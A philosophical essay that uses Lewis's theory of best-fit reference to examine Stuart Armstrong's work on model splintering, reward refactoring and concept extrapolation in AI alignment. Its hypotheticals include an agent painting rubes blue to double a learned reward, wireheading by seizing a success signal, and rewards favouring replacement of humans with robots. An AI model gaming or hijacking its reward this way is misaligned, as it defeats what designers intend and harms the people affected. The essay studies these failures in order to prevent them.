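# Model Splintering, Concept Extrapolation and Ontology Identification Compared with Best-Fit Reference

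## How a term can refer when nothing fits it perfectly

A term's reference is the thing it stands for. "Mars" refers to a planet and "water" to a chemical compound, while "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from burning things, refers to nothing. Philosophers disagree about how words get their references. On one family of views, speakers associate a set of beliefs with a word, and the word refers to whatever those beliefs are true of. But some of the beliefs are usually false. If a word needed a perfect match, people who thought whales were fish would have had no word for whales. The usual solution is best-fit reference, on which a term refers to whatever fits the beliefs best, provided the fit is good enough.

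Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, face a similar problem. Designers give a system a goal using concepts that worked well in a familiar setting. Later the system meets situations where the properties that used to mark out a concept no longer occur together, which the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering. Extending the concept to those situations is called concept extrapolation. The system may also come to describe the world in quite different terms, and then someone has to link the old goal to the right things in the new description, a task known as ontology identification. The proposals for these tasks are not theories of reference, but each needs a way to decide what an old term should now apply to, and philosophers have worked out in some detail what that decision involves.

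### The detective's story

The philosopher David Lewis described the method in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and again in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), which introduces it with a detective story. He wanted to know how new scientific terms get their meaning. He thought there was a general way to define them in the vocabulary already available, while most philosophers of science at the time thought this was usually impossible.

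In Lewis's story, a detective tells the people gathered in a country house that X, Y and Z plotted the death of Mr. Body. X had once been Body's partner in the Ugandan gold fields. On Tuesday night, Y set a time bomb in the attic. X then gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and fired into the study as the bomb exploded. The audience has never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" used this way, and the detective does not explain them. Everyone still understands them by the end, because X is whoever did what X does in the story, and likewise for Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, the audience must conclude that X is Plum.

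X's role is everything the story contains about X. Plum is the realizer of that role, the thing that satisfies all of it.

The recipe is easiest to see with one new term. Write the theory that introduces the term t as a single long sentence, T[t]. Put a variable x wherever t occurs. The result, T[x], is a condition that a thing may or may not meet, and apart from the variable it contains only words that people already understood. Lewis's definition is then:

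t = the one and only x such that T[x]

The phrase "one and only" requires that exactly one thing meet the condition, or in logical notation, ∃y ∀x (T[x] ↔ x = y). If exactly one thing does, t names it. If nothing does, or several things do, t names nothing. Lewis compares these failures to "the moon of Venus" and "the moon of Mars", since Venus has no moon and Mars has two. Both phrases still have meaning, because people know what it would take for each to name something. In the same way, "phlogiston" has a meaning although there is no phlogiston.

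When there are several new terms, variables replace them all at once, and an ordered list, such as Plum, Peacock, Mustard, satisfies the condition. A theorist can therefore characterise belief partly through desire and desire partly through belief without circularity, because variables replace both words. The older words, however, must keep their usual meanings. The philosopher John Winnie had published a proof that scientific theories cannot have a unique realizer, and *How to Define Theoretical Terms* replies that he reached his extra realizers by letting some of the old words change their application. If "attic" and "bigger than" keep their usual meanings, the proof no longer threatens the method.

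Later scientists can use such a definition to find out what a term refers to. Suppose physiologists posit a hormone, knowing only which cells secrete it and which reactions it regulates. Biochemists then discover that those cells secrete a substance with a certain formula, that it regulates those reactions, and that the cells secrete nothing else. Lewis stressed that the identity of the hormone with that substance follows by deduction, whereas the common view was that scientists adopt such identities as extra laws to make their theory tidier. He also stressed the finding that the cells secrete nothing else, because without it the biochemists would have a realizer but no proof that it was the only one.

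### One clause false

Suppose the detective got one detail wrong, and Y actually went to the attic at 11:37. Strictly, the story is then true of nobody, so the definition above would leave all three names without a referent, even X's, although X did just what the detective described. Hardly anyone would conclude that the names refer to nobody. Plum, Peacock and Mustard are near-realizers because they satisfy everything else in a long story. In 1972 Lewis changed the rule so that the names refer to them. Under the new rule, a term names its nearest realizer, provided that one candidate is nearer than all others and is near enough.

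A candidate can fit a term better than any rival and still fit it badly, so it must also fit well enough. Daniel Nolan includes both requirements in *Lewis's Philosophical Method*, where he says that to count as pain, or as the colour red, a property must play enough of the relevant role and more of it than any rival does.

Lewis never offers a measure of how near a near-realization must be. He calls the notion "hard to analyze, but easy to understand" and sets it aside for simplicity. The earlier paper, *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, is more tentative. It allows that people "might want to say" that terms name the nearest candidate, then suggests a way to keep this complication out of the logic. T is replaced with a slightly weaker theory, T′, whose exact realizers are the near-realizers of T, and T′ is treated as the theory that introduced the terms. In the detective example, T′ would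 leave the time of Y's visit a little vague. But to write T′, somebody must already know which departures from T are slight, which is the question Lewis leaves open.

Near-realizers matter most when theories change, as they nearly always do. Once physicists correct the theory that introduced "electron", even slightly, they no longer believe that anything realizes the original. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* considers two accounts of what the word then means. On the first, it takes its meaning from whichever version of the theory physicists currently accept. Its meaning then shifts with every revision, and two physicists who disagree about the exact value of a constant mean different things by "electron". On the second, the word keeps its original meaning and names whatever comes nearest to realizing the original theory, so a historian of physics knows more about the meaning of "electron"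 than a working physicist does. Lewis found each account defensible despite its drawbacks and declined to choose. The designers of an AI system that revises its own model of the world face a similar practical choice. They can hold the system to the first description of its goal or let the description change along with the model.

### Which clauses count, and how much

No detective ever introduced the word "pain". For everyday words like this, Lewis proposed to collect platitudes, claims so familiar that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does too: that toothache is a kind of pain, say, or that people in pain tend to behave in certain ways. A few may be false. So instead of joining them all with "and", he forms what he calls a cluster, which requires only that most of them hold. With three platitudes, A, B and C, the cluster is:

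(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

Whatever satisfies any two of the three platitudes satisfies the cluster. This is a simple but rather blunt way to tolerate error, because it gives every platitude the same weight and sorts candidates only into those that pass and those that don't. If one candidate satisfies only A and B and another satisfies all three, both pass. They would therefore tie under a definition that requires exactly one realizer, even though the second plainly fits better. The rule about the nearest realizer is still needed to select the second.

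Lewis recognized that some platitudes might count for more than others. One example is the claim that nobody ever believes they are in pain without being in pain. A theorist could take it out of the cluster and make it compulsory, so that any set of states that violates it is not even a near-realizer. The belief that one is in pain could then never be mistaken. But if someone's brain ever produced the state that normally counts as that belief without the state that normally counts as pain, this person would have no mental states at all, since mental terms either all refer or all fail to refer. Lewis neither endorses nor rejects the compulsory version. The facts about the brain are the same either way, so the weighting can decide whether this person has mental states.

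Enlarging the role does not fully solve the problem either. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* points out that a theory with more clauses is less likely to have several realizers but more likely to have none.

### Ties

Suppose the detective's story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and also, by coincidence, of Green, White and Scarlet. Lewis was building on the work of Rudolf Carnap, whose treatment of theoretical terms would have "X" name either Plum or Green, with nothing to settle which. Lewis rejected this because only an arbitrary choice could settle it. He concluded that "X" names nobody and that the story is false.

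Part of Lewis's argument in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* is that scientists seem to hope that exactly one thing realizes each theory. He sees no good reason for them to give up that hope, so he thinks it fair to say that a theory with two realizers has failed. He admits that this standard would be too strict if multiple realizers were unavoidable. To test his view against Carnap's, he suggests telling an audience that a theory has two realizers and seeing whether they call it false. If they could not decide, the two views would be rival proposals for refining a convention that leaves the matter open.

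By 1972, Lewis also treats a term as empty when two near-realizers are equally near and nothing is nearer. This is harsh, because a term with two candidates that each miss a single clause then counts as just as empty as "phlogiston", whose candidates miss nearly every clause.

Lewis was later less strict about cases where several things fit a term equally well, at least when the term is vague. His "Many, But Almost One" (1993) discusses a cat that is shedding hairs, so that many slightly different lumps of matter are equally good candidates for being the cat. He still holds that there is a cat. One solution he defends is that speakers have never decided which lump the word applies to, and that a sentence about the cat is true if it would be true whichever lump they chose. Hartry Field's idea of partial denotation offers another way to handle such ties, by letting a term refer partly to each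 of several things.

### "Value" as an imperfect fit

Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989, reprinted 1999) discusses the word "value", whose best candidate referent may lack something that matters. Lewis roughly defines a value as something people would tend to value under conditions ideal for valuing it. Nolan's *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021) explains the parts of this definition. To value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when a person has a full imaginative acquaintance with the thing. The "people" may be everyone or, if dispositions vary enough, only the speaker.

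This candidate fills much of the role. It places values among facts about human psychology, with nothing supernatural added, and it explains why recognising a value tends to go with some motivation to pursue it. It fits less well with the conviction that values do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Lewis says his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed, but that it comes "too close for comfort".

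The Australian philosopher John Mackie argued in 1977 that objective values would have to be very strange, able to move anyone who knew of them, and that there are none. He concluded that ordinary moral judgement rests on a mistake, a position known as error theory. Near the end of the 1989 paper, Lewis grants that Mackie is right strictly speaking, since nothing fits the term "value" perfectly. But if an imperfect fit is enough, there are plenty of values, namely the things people are disposed to value. A philosopher can announce the absence of values as a terrible discovery, dismiss the question as empty, or say calmly that value, like simultaneity after Einstein, is not quite what people took it to be. Lewis preferred the calm response, but he thought the choice was largely a matter of temperament, because nobody has the authority to say how good a fit is good enough.

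That is a large concession because the threshold can be the whole dispute about "value", even though it hardly matters for "X", where Plum misses one clause out of dozens. Supporters of Mackie and Lewis could agree on every candidate and its failings, and still disagree about whether there are any values. Michael Smith (1989), in a paper also called *Dispositional Theories of Value*, similarly observes that a philosopher can accept a dispositional account of what moral judgements are about and still claim, much as Mackie does, that none of them is true.

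### Jackson's moral functionalism

Frank Jackson's *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) applies Lewis's recipe to the whole moral vocabulary at once. Jackson and Philip Pettit call this position moral functionalism. The body of belief is folk morality, the network of opinions and principles that anyone with a sense of right and wrong has more or less mastered. Some of its clauses link plain descriptions to moral verdicts, such as the claim that killing people on purpose is usually wrong. Others link moral terms to each other, for example that good people tend to do what is right. A third group links moral judgement to action, for example that someone who judges an act right usually has at least some desire to do it. Jackson replaces "right", "good", "fair" and the other moral terms with variables, and rightness is then the property that occupies the place of "right" in the network. He argues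 that people could in principle specify this property without moral words.

Current folk morality is full of disagreement, so Jackson takes the role from mature folk morality, which is what the current version would become once people had debated and reflected as far as they could. No one can yet write out the role in full, because it depends on where that debate and reflection would lead. Jackson supposes that people would converge. If they did not, there would be no single role, and "right" might pick out different properties for different communities.

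In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith raises another difficulty, which he calls the permutation problem. Colour words illustrate it best. If we remove every colour word from the platitudes about colour, what remains for red looks much like what remains for green. Each is a property that causes things to look a certain way in normal light and that resembles some of its neighbours more than others. Several assignments of properties to colour words would then fit equally well, and under Lewis's rule for ties, none of the words would refer. The moral network is probably less vulnerable because clauses about killing or promise-keeping connect it to facts outside itself, though it is less clear whether those connections are strong enough.

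### Six steps

Best-fit reference amounts to a search, and the search has six steps.

1. State the role: produce a list of everything that people believe about the referent, including how it relates to other things and which cases the term covers, in words whose meaning is already settled.
2. Weight its parts: assign each clause an importance, and mark any clause that no candidate may violate.
3. Generate candidates: supply a range of possible referents wide enough to include the best one.
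4. Score them: determine how much of the weighted role each candidate satisfies.
5. Handle ties: supply a rule for what the term refers to when two or more candidates come out equal.
6. Apply a threshold: fix a score below which the term refers to nothing, however far the best candidate is ahead of its rivals.

Lewis is most explicit about how to state the role and how to handle ties. He says very little about how to generate candidates. In his country house example the suspects are already present, and in science he relies on a later theory to supply them. For scoring and for the threshold, he trusts the judgement of competent speakers. That is reasonable for a philosopher of language, since he is studying those speakers' words, and they mostly agree that getting one time wrong does not clear Plum. An engineer who wants a machine to run the search has to find a way to give it each of these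 judgements.

### Features, labels and rewards

Machine learning usually starts from examples, whereas Lewis starts from platitudes. Engineers choose a general-purpose model with many adjustable numbers and then train it, which means that an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the model does well on the examples. A feature is a property that the model uses to describe situations, such as colour, temperature or the presence of an edge in an image. Engineers sometimes choose the features, but large models mostly form their own during training, and these may not correspond to any human word.

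An example is labelled if someone has attached the right answer to it, as when a photograph of a mushroom comes with the tag "edible". The photograph alone is unlabelled data. Unlabelled data is often plentiful and easy to collect, while labels tend to be scarce because a person usually has to supply them. A model that learns to assign labels is a classifier. Like a role, labels help fix which cases a term covers, but they do so only for the cases someone has labelled, and they don't include the reason a case belongs.

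Other systems, called agents, act in the world or in a simulation of it. Their designers often express the goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by making it more likely to behave in ways that earn a high total. For example, a cleaning robot might get one point for each piece of litter it puts in a bin. The reward function is only as good as the features it relies on, which here are the properties the robot's model uses to identify litter.

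Training examples come from some range of circumstances, called the training distribution, in which certain things are common and others rare or absent. When a model does well on fresh examples from that distribution, this is good evidence about how it will do on further ones, but much weaker evidence about how it will do on examples from outside. Suppose the robot has trained only in offices, where the litter was exactly the small loose objects on the floor. Its owner then takes it to a beach, where a child wants to keep a collection of small, loose shells, and nobody wants a rotting mattress that is neither small nor loose. "Small loose object" and "thing that nobody wants" picked out the same items in every office, so none of the robot's rewards is evidence for one over the other.

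## Rubes and bleggs: a formal account of features coming apart

In 2020 Armstrong formally described cases like that of the robot on the beach. He took his main example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, who had imagined a factory that sorts two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow in the dark. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow. As long as every object is one or the other, a worker can sort by colour, shape or touch and get the same two piles. Then a furred red egg turns up that contains vanadium but doesn't glow, and the worker has to decide which properties mattered.

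Armstrong thought the worker could do without a theory of what a rube really is, since the factory only has to deal with the odd objects that reach it. He took a similar view of AI safety, where theorists often start from an ideal reasoner and ask how closely a real system approximates it. One such ideal is AIXI, a hypothetical agent that treats every possible computer program as a potential explanation of its observations. If those observations stopped fitting classical physics and started fitting quantum mechanics, AIXI would shift its confidence from some programs to others, as it does after any observation. Nothing in the calculation would show that this shift had left a goal stated in classical terms without a clear meaning. Ethics doesn't even have an ideal to approximate, because nobody has a complete moral theory that a machine could use. So Armstrong studied the step from one imperfect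 model to the next.

### Models and their refinements

In this formalism a model consists of three things, M = {F, E, Q}.

- F is a set of features, each with a name and a range of possible values. A feature can have several values at once, or none. White light, for instance, has many frequencies and no height.
- E is a set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is meant to hold. For Newtonian mechanics, E leaves out extreme speeds and gravitational fields.
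- Q is a probability distribution. If E₁ and E₂ are two parts of E, then Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that the world is in E₁, given that it is in E₂.

The names of the features don't determine what the features represent. In F, temperature and frequency are both just positive numbers. One of them is temperature because Q relates it in a particular way to pressure, volume and amount of gas. Q therefore helps define a feature, much as the detective's story defines "X".

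A refinement is a move to a new model, M′ = {F′, E′, Q′}, that covers every situation the old one did and does at least as well by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. Armstrong links the two with a map, q, which takes environments in E′ back to environments in E. The map may leave out parts of E′, since the new model can include situations that the old one never covered, but every environment in E must have at least one counterpart in E′. To compare the models fairly, he translates the new probabilities into the old terms:

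Q′₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q′(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

Here q⁻¹(E₁) is everything in E′ that q sends to E₁. The new model is a refinement if Q′₀ is at least as good as Q.

Gases provide a real example. The old model has four features: pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance. Its Q is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which is the same for all gases, and its E contains only conditions near standard temperature and pressure, where the law works well. The new model adds a fifth feature, the volume that the gas's molecules themselves take up per mole. Its Q′ can then express the van der Waals equations, which differ from gas to gas. The map q drops the fifth feature, so a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure are different environments in the new model but the same environment in the old one. Averaged over the different gases, the van der Waals equations are at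 least as accurate as the ideal gas law, so the new model is a refinement of the old one.

Splitting one old situation into several new ones causes trouble only if the new model offers more than one way to extend the goal. If a factory's goal is to keep a tank below a certain pressure, distinguishing nitrogen from oxygen causes no trouble, because the goal still makes sense for both.

### A reward that pays double for blue cubes

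Suppose the old model of the sorting factory has only two features, red and smooth. Every object in E is a rube or a blegg, so under Q an object is red if and only if it is smooth. A reward function R counts the red objects. The refined model adds two features, cube and dark, where "dark" means the object doesn't glow. It can also represent blue cubes, though it gives them probability zero.

A refactoring of R is a reward function R′ on the new model that agrees with R wherever the old model applied:

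R′(e) = R(q(e)), for every environment e that q maps back to E

Counting red objects in the new model is a refactoring of R. But so is counting smooth objects, or cubes, because in every environment that the old model covered the totals are the same. In fact any weighted mixture of the four features works, provided that the weights add up to 1. Some of these mixtures are very odd. Armstrong imagines a human who labels objects by colour alone, while an AI that can detect all four features learns this reward from the labels:

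cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red

The weights are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which add up to 1. An ordinary rube has all four features and scores 1, and an ordinary blegg has none and scores 0. Checking these scores against the labels cannot reveal that the AI has wrongly learned to count redness as evidence against an object being a rube.

| Object | Human's rule (red) | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
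| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth, dark blue cube | 0 | 2 |
| Furred, dark red cube | 1 | 0.5 |
| Furred, dark red egg | 1 | −0.5 |

An agent with this reward and a supply of paint could double its score by painting every rube blue. Blue cubes had probability zero in training, but that probability describes a world where nobody is trying to raise the reward, and an agent can change the world so that rare objects become common.

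Armstrong considers a milder case, in which the AI sometimes sees only an object's colour. The wrong sign on "red" then does no harm, because the AI can still infer from Q that a red object is also a smooth, dark cube, and so treats it as a rube. This works only while Q remains true. If the other three features became independent of colour, each present in half of all objects, a red object about which nothing else was known would have an expected reward of 0 and a blue one an expected reward of 1, so the AI would prefer the blue ones.

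### Why the definition needs the word "simply"

Under Armstrong's first definition of reward splintering, a refinement splinters R if R has several refactorings that disagree about some environment with non-zero probability. Moving from two features to four does not splinter R, because all the refactorings agree about ordinary rubes and bleggs. Lewis's rule for ties would be stricter. If "rube" could equally well refer to the red things or the smooth things, it would refer to nothing, even if no object had ever been one without the other.

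Extra detail can be harmless too. Suppose the AI learns to distinguish red from reddish purple and blue from bluish purple. If all the reddish-purple objects are rubes in every other way, and all the bluish-purple ones are bleggs, there is still only one sensible total.

But this definition is too broad, because the reward splinters as soon as anything is added to the world. If a factory has a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, and one furred rube is added, counting red objects and counting smooth objects give totals that differ by one. The reward has then splintered, however unlikely the new object was. It splinters even if the added object is a perfect rube that contains palladium. One refactoring counts every red object, and another counts every red object except the new one. Both agree with R on everything in the old model, but they disagree about the new rube. The same construction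 works if the factory merely stays open for a few seconds longer than the training period.

This is a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past evidence alone cannot explain why people expect the next one to be green.

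Armstrong's remedy is to consider only natural refactorings. A natural refactoring R′ must approximately agree with R wherever the old model applied. It must also have a simple definition in terms of R and the new features, and the new features must themselves be simply defined. A refinement splinters a reward function if there is no natural refactoring, or if there are several that differ by more than some tolerance. He applies the same test to a single feature by treating "the feature has this value" as a reward. His example is mass, which splinters when physicists move from Newtonian mechanics to special relativity.

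Armstrong calls the qualifications in this definition "weaselly" and suggests replacing them with degrees of naturalness and of splintering, though he doesn't supply a scale. The definition's tolerance of rare exceptions is also a problem. One furred rube among a billion barely changes the count, which suggests that the AI can ignore it, but a single exception can matter a great deal if it is, for example, a person whom a machine has mistaken for a mannequin.

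The meaning of "simply" also depends on which features are chosen. In Armstrong's example, a new feature could record either the temperature or its difference from the usual temperature. A rule that is short in terms of one can be complicated in terms of the other, so the choice can change which refactorings count as natural. The same problem arises in Goodman's puzzle, where "green" would be the complicated term for someone whose basic colour words were "grue" and its mirror image "bleen". The requirement that the features themselves be simply defined is meant to prevent this, but it relies on a prior standard of simplicity.

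Sometimes the exception is correct. One commenter on Armstrong's work imagined a manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a glass case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave both alone, although "sort every rube except this one" looks just like the rules that the definition is supposed to exclude. The exception is easy to state if the robot has a feature for "on display", but without that feature the right rule looks the same as a grue-like rule.

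### The blockchain objection

Daniel Filan pressed this point in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on an AI safety research podcast. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day, so almost every day its length reaches a value nobody has seen before. Any goal can be extended in one way that stays the same when the next block arrives and in another that reverses. Filan asked whether this means that models splinter all the time.

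Armstrong agreed that the space of possible continuations is huge and always growing, but said that the space of useful and acceptable ones isn't. Filan then gave a harder case. He wants his bank balance to be high. One continuation is that he always will, and another is that he will want it to be low once the blockchain reaches a certain length. An AI that is unsure between two goals can often find a compromise that does fairly well on both, but after that point the second goal is the reverse of the first, so no such compromise exists. The AI also can't ignore every new feature, because some, such as whether anyone is still conscious, matter enormously.

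Armstrong had several answers. The most convincing is that if someone's preferences were going to reverse on a certain date, he would expect hints of it beforehand, such as plans to cash out. Without such hints, an AI should ignore the possibility of a reversal, just as scientists ignore grue-like hypotheses about emeralds. He would also penalize complicated continuations, but he did not want to rely on this.

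Another answer was that strange continuations cancel out. For each one in which a person suddenly stops caring about something, there is one in which they suddenly care twice as much. Filan objected that the average of a goal and its opposite is zero, which would leave the AI indifferent to everything. The result depends on which continuations the AI includes. If a preference now has strength 1, then 0 and 2 average to 1, but a full reversal is −1, and only a continuation of strength 3 would balance it. To know that these are the right pairs, with equal weights, the AI would need a prior, which is a set of probabilities it holds before seeing the evidence. Armstrong compared the problem to induction, and Filan replied that induction can rely on a prior. Armstrong then named two sources for one, complexity and the observation that no other part of human values behaves this way.

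He also appealed to meta-preferences, people's preferences about their own preferences. Most people would say no if asked whether they would like their values to reverse when the blockchain grows. Filan asked how a programmer would implement this in code. Armstrong suggested scoring each continuation on several criteria, including simplicity, fit with meta-preferences and an explicit rule against reversals for no reason, and choosing the one with the best total.

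This rule would probably handle the blockchain. But "for no reason" means "for no reason that people would consider relevant", and relevance is what the word "simply" was supposed to capture. Armstrong more or less concedes this. He compares his rule with a filter that treats every article written as a list as clickbait. The filter's programmers have built in a value judgement, perhaps without noticing. That may be acceptable as engineering, but the formalism still depends on a standard of naturalness that it cannot supply.

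### Going back to the training model

A chain of natural steps can hide a splintering. Suppose every red object in training is a cube and every blue object is an egg, while in the wider world colour and shape are independent. The first model covers only the training environment and has one feature, colour. Its reward is the number of red objects.

If this model is extended to the wider world without adding any features, the reward has one natural continuation, which is to count red objects. If shape is then added as a second feature, there is still only one, because the reward already counts red objects in a world that contains red eggs and blue cubes. Nothing splinters at either step. But if the AI goes directly from the training model to the model with both features and the wider world, it finds two natural continuations, since the original reward could have been counting red objects or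 cubes.

The first step of the chain settled this question, because the model had no feature for shape and "red" was the only option. After that, an accidental limit of the model's features looked like part of the goal. Armstrong concludes that an AI should always check for splintering against a model of the training environment, not the latest version of its reward. Lewis left open whether "electron" keeps its original meaning or takes its meaning from each new version of the theory, but Armstrong chooses the original meaning for rewards that come from training.

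The same check can reveal problems that nobody could have seen in training. Suppose the AI learns only later that the rubes in its training environment contained palladium and the bleggs contained vanadium, and that many rubes in the wider world contain vanadium. The metals correlated perfectly with the other features in training but no longer do, so the reward splinters. The AI can discover this even though neither it nor its human supervisor knew about the metals during training, but it needs some way to find out what the training objects contained.

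Armstrong also hopes to detect wireheading this way, in which an agent takes control of the signal that measures its success and stops pursuing what the signal was supposed to measure. He imagines a model with ten features, five for the real properties of rubes and bleggs and five for the AI's detector readings of those properties. The two sets always match in training. Once the AI considers situations in which a detector could be wrong, the reward can be extended in two ways, based on either the objects or the readings, and the AI should notice the conflict before it acts on either.

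Armstrong offers several options for what the system should do next. It could ask a human when the answer would be most informative. It could become more cautious the more its reward splinters, for example by choosing actions that do reasonably well on every natural refactoring. Or it could try to keep the world within the range where the refactorings agree. Each option lets the system act without choosing between equally good refactorings itself, so a glass case of purple rubes would cause it some difficulty but not a catastrophe.

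Asking a human helps only if the human has an answer. Armstrong imagines that Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. A Greek of Homer's time would probably have felt that the word had one definite meaning, but it has since covered reputation, chastity, vengeance, nobility of soul and personal integrity, among other things. Armstrong expects the same to happen to "happiness". He says that there is no answer yet to whether a being without memory or a sense of identity would be happy, and that people will have to choose one, although some answers are already clearly wrong, such as counting statues of happy people as happy.

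### Keeping the background in place

Some features never vary in training. An AI that learns to tell happy humans from sad ones sees no robots in either group, so nothing in its reward counts against replacing everyone with cheerful humanoid robots. Armstrong's proposal is to penalise worlds that are unlike the training environment. If Q(e) is the probability of a world e in the training model, then log Q(e) is zero for a world that was certain and increasingly negative for less likely ones. His feature-preserving reward is:

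(max R − R) · log Q(e)

Here R is the original reward of the world e, and max R is the highest value that R reaches in training.

The formula does not do its job. The first factor shrinks as R rises and is zero when R is at its maximum, and the whole product is then zero as well, however small Q(e) is. Since the product is never positive within the training range, zero is also the best possible score. Suppose R runs from 0 to 10. An ordinary world with R = 9 and a probability of one in a hundred scores 1 × log 0.01, or about −4.6. A world of robots with R = 10 and a probability of one in a billion scores 0 × (−20.7), which is 0. The AI would choose the robots. (If their probability were exactly zero, the logarithm would be infinite and the product undefined. Armstrong suggests putting a floor under the logarithm, and then the product is zero again.)

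The problem gets worse outside the training range. If an AI applied the same formula in a world with R = 11, the first factor would be −1 and the product would be positive. The AI would then get more reward the further the world moved from the training range.

Armstrong also mentions adding the product, times some constant α, to the original reward. That doesn't help either, because the product is still zero wherever R is at its maximum. Adding α log Q(e) directly would be better, because the penalty would apply to every world. In the example, the ordinary world would score higher than the robots whenever α was more than about 0.06. But someone would have to choose α, and a value that works for these numbers might fail for others.

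Even a repaired formula would be too strict, as Armstrong recognises. If the date is a feature, every day after the end of training is atypical. Humans who lack some trait that everyone in the training set happened to share would count against a world. Armstrong suggests that designers add examples, such as robots labelled as not happy humans, so that the reward covers the difference. They can also permit certain features to change, although each permission is another opportunity for error. For example, a medical AI that has seen only healthy people finds working digestion and brain activity together, and its designers could allow the two to vary independently so that it concentrates on the brain.

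The underlying problem is that a feature's frequency does not indicate its importance. Armstrong describes an automatic taxi that learns from recordings of trips to the airport. In every recording the passengers arrive alive and the car is yellow. If the taxi has to give up one of these regularities to go faster, the recordings provide no reason to give up the color rather than the passengers' survival. Lewis allowed a theorist to make one platitude compulsory. Somebody would likewise have to mark survival as compulsory here, because log Q(e) treats it the same way as the car's color.

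### Leaving the training distribution without changing the model

Armstrong presented splintering as a way to describe what happens when a system leaves its training distribution. AI safety researcher Koen Holtman replied that these are different problems. He described a classifier that sorts colour photographs into cats and dogs. It has trained only on black cats and white dogs and has learned to go by colour, so it mistakes a white cat for a dog. The white cat is outside the training distribution, but the classifier's features and probabilities haven't changed, so refinement cannot have caused the error. Holtman would say that splintering results from changes a learning system makes to itself, which leaving the distribution doesn't require. Alternatively, he was willing to let "splintering" cover both, as an effect with two causes.

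Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, given that ideas for one problem might help with the other. Holtman answered that the two problems call for different prevention. In the first case, designers can improve the system's surroundings or help it detect changes in them. In the second, they can change the learning process to make dangerous refinements less likely. He agreed that once something has gone wrong, the options are much the same, such as switching the system off. Armstrong was more interested in what the agent could do on its own before anyone had to switch it off.

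Armstrong's definitions give him a good reply to the formal point, because they count a move to a larger set of environments with the same features as a refinement. "Black animal" and "cat-shaped animal" are two ways to extend the training labels, and they conflict once E includes white cats, so the formalism can represent Holtman's case. But Holtman's classifier contains only the colour rule. It applies that rule to a white cat with no sign that another was possible, and a definition that mentions several natural refactorings does not help a system that has formed only one.

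Holtman also proposed preventing splintering by stating the reward only in terms of features that no refinement will ever alter, such as physical sensor readings and motor commands. This would keep the reward's meaning fixed, but not the link between the readings and what the designers care about, which is the link that fails in wireheading.

### Measuring how far two models differ

In later posts Armstrong recast the formalism in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the transformations between them, called morphisms. Here the objects are models, and a morphism is a relation between the possible worlds of two models that respects their probabilities. In *Generalised models as a category*, he writes that he is "not fully sold" on category theory but that it forces one to think carefully. At first a morphism required the models to fit together exactly, as two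 views of one underlying reality. This excluded the step from Newton's physics to Einstein's, because the two theories give slightly different predictions even where both work well.

So *Generalised models* relaxes the requirement that the models fit exactly, and measures how far they are from doing so. For a relation r, the distance L(r) is the smallest total change to the two models' probabilities that would make them fit exactly, and it is zero only if they already do. In *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, Armstrong (2021) suggests using L(r) to measure the severity of a change in an agent's ontology, the set of objects and features it uses to model the world. He notes that L(r) ignores how the features themselves change, and that it can be low merely because the situations where the models differ are unlikely.

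That second limitation is serious for a goal. Suppose rubes and bleggs are equally common in the training model, and a new model with the same features replaces one blegg in every million objects with a blue cube. If r matches each kind of object with itself, L(r) is 0.000002. But the learned reward function gives double reward for every blue cube, and the agent may be able to make more of them by painting rubes blue.

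The mathematics has not gone much further. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, which a category theorist published in 2022, concludes that nobody has yet identified the right class of morphisms. It argues that none of the conditions Armstrong tried captures the changes that matter, including ordinary updating of probabilities on new evidence. There is little to prove until someone finds the right morphisms. Mathematicians could then hope for theorems that guarantee a safe update under certain conditions, or show that a given procedure must sometimes fail. The post also observes that a generalised model records only a model's predictions, not the equations behind them. The author approves, since any fixed notation would limit which models the formalism could express. But a definition that relies on what can be "simply" stated needs some notation to state it in.

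Armstrong's own assessment is similar. In *"Generalised" models*, slides for a talk, he says the formalism handles changes of environment well but doesn't properly integrate features or improvements to Q, so transitions between models are still hard to understand. He told AXRP that the formalism may be too general, and that he wasn't sure it was useful except as a tool for thinking.

### Which steps of the search it performs

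Viewed as a best-fit search, the formalism is strongest in its treatment of ties. It defines when two candidates conflict, excludes conflicts that make no difference, and shows why an AI has to look for the remaining conflicts from the training model. Its suggestions for what to do next are also more useful to an engineer than Lewis's conclusion that the term is empty.

The formalism specifies only part of a role. The training reward fixes which cases the goal covers, and Q records how features go together, but neither includes the reasons people would give for caring about a rube. The parts have no weights, as the yellow taxi shows. The formalism gives two standards for scoring candidates, agreement with the old reward and simplicity, but no way to measure simplicity or to trade it off against agreement. A threshold exists in principle, because a reward splinters if it has no natural refactoring,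 but Armstrong doesn't say how unnatural the best candidate must be before the AI should give up on it.

The equation for a refactoring also defines an enormous space of candidates, but it doesn't provide a way to find the few worth considering. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong called finding them one of the bigger challenges, bigger than choosing between them. He said most of the problem is already solved if an AI is hesitating between videos of happy humans and actual happy humans.

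## Image classifiers trained on two features that always agreed

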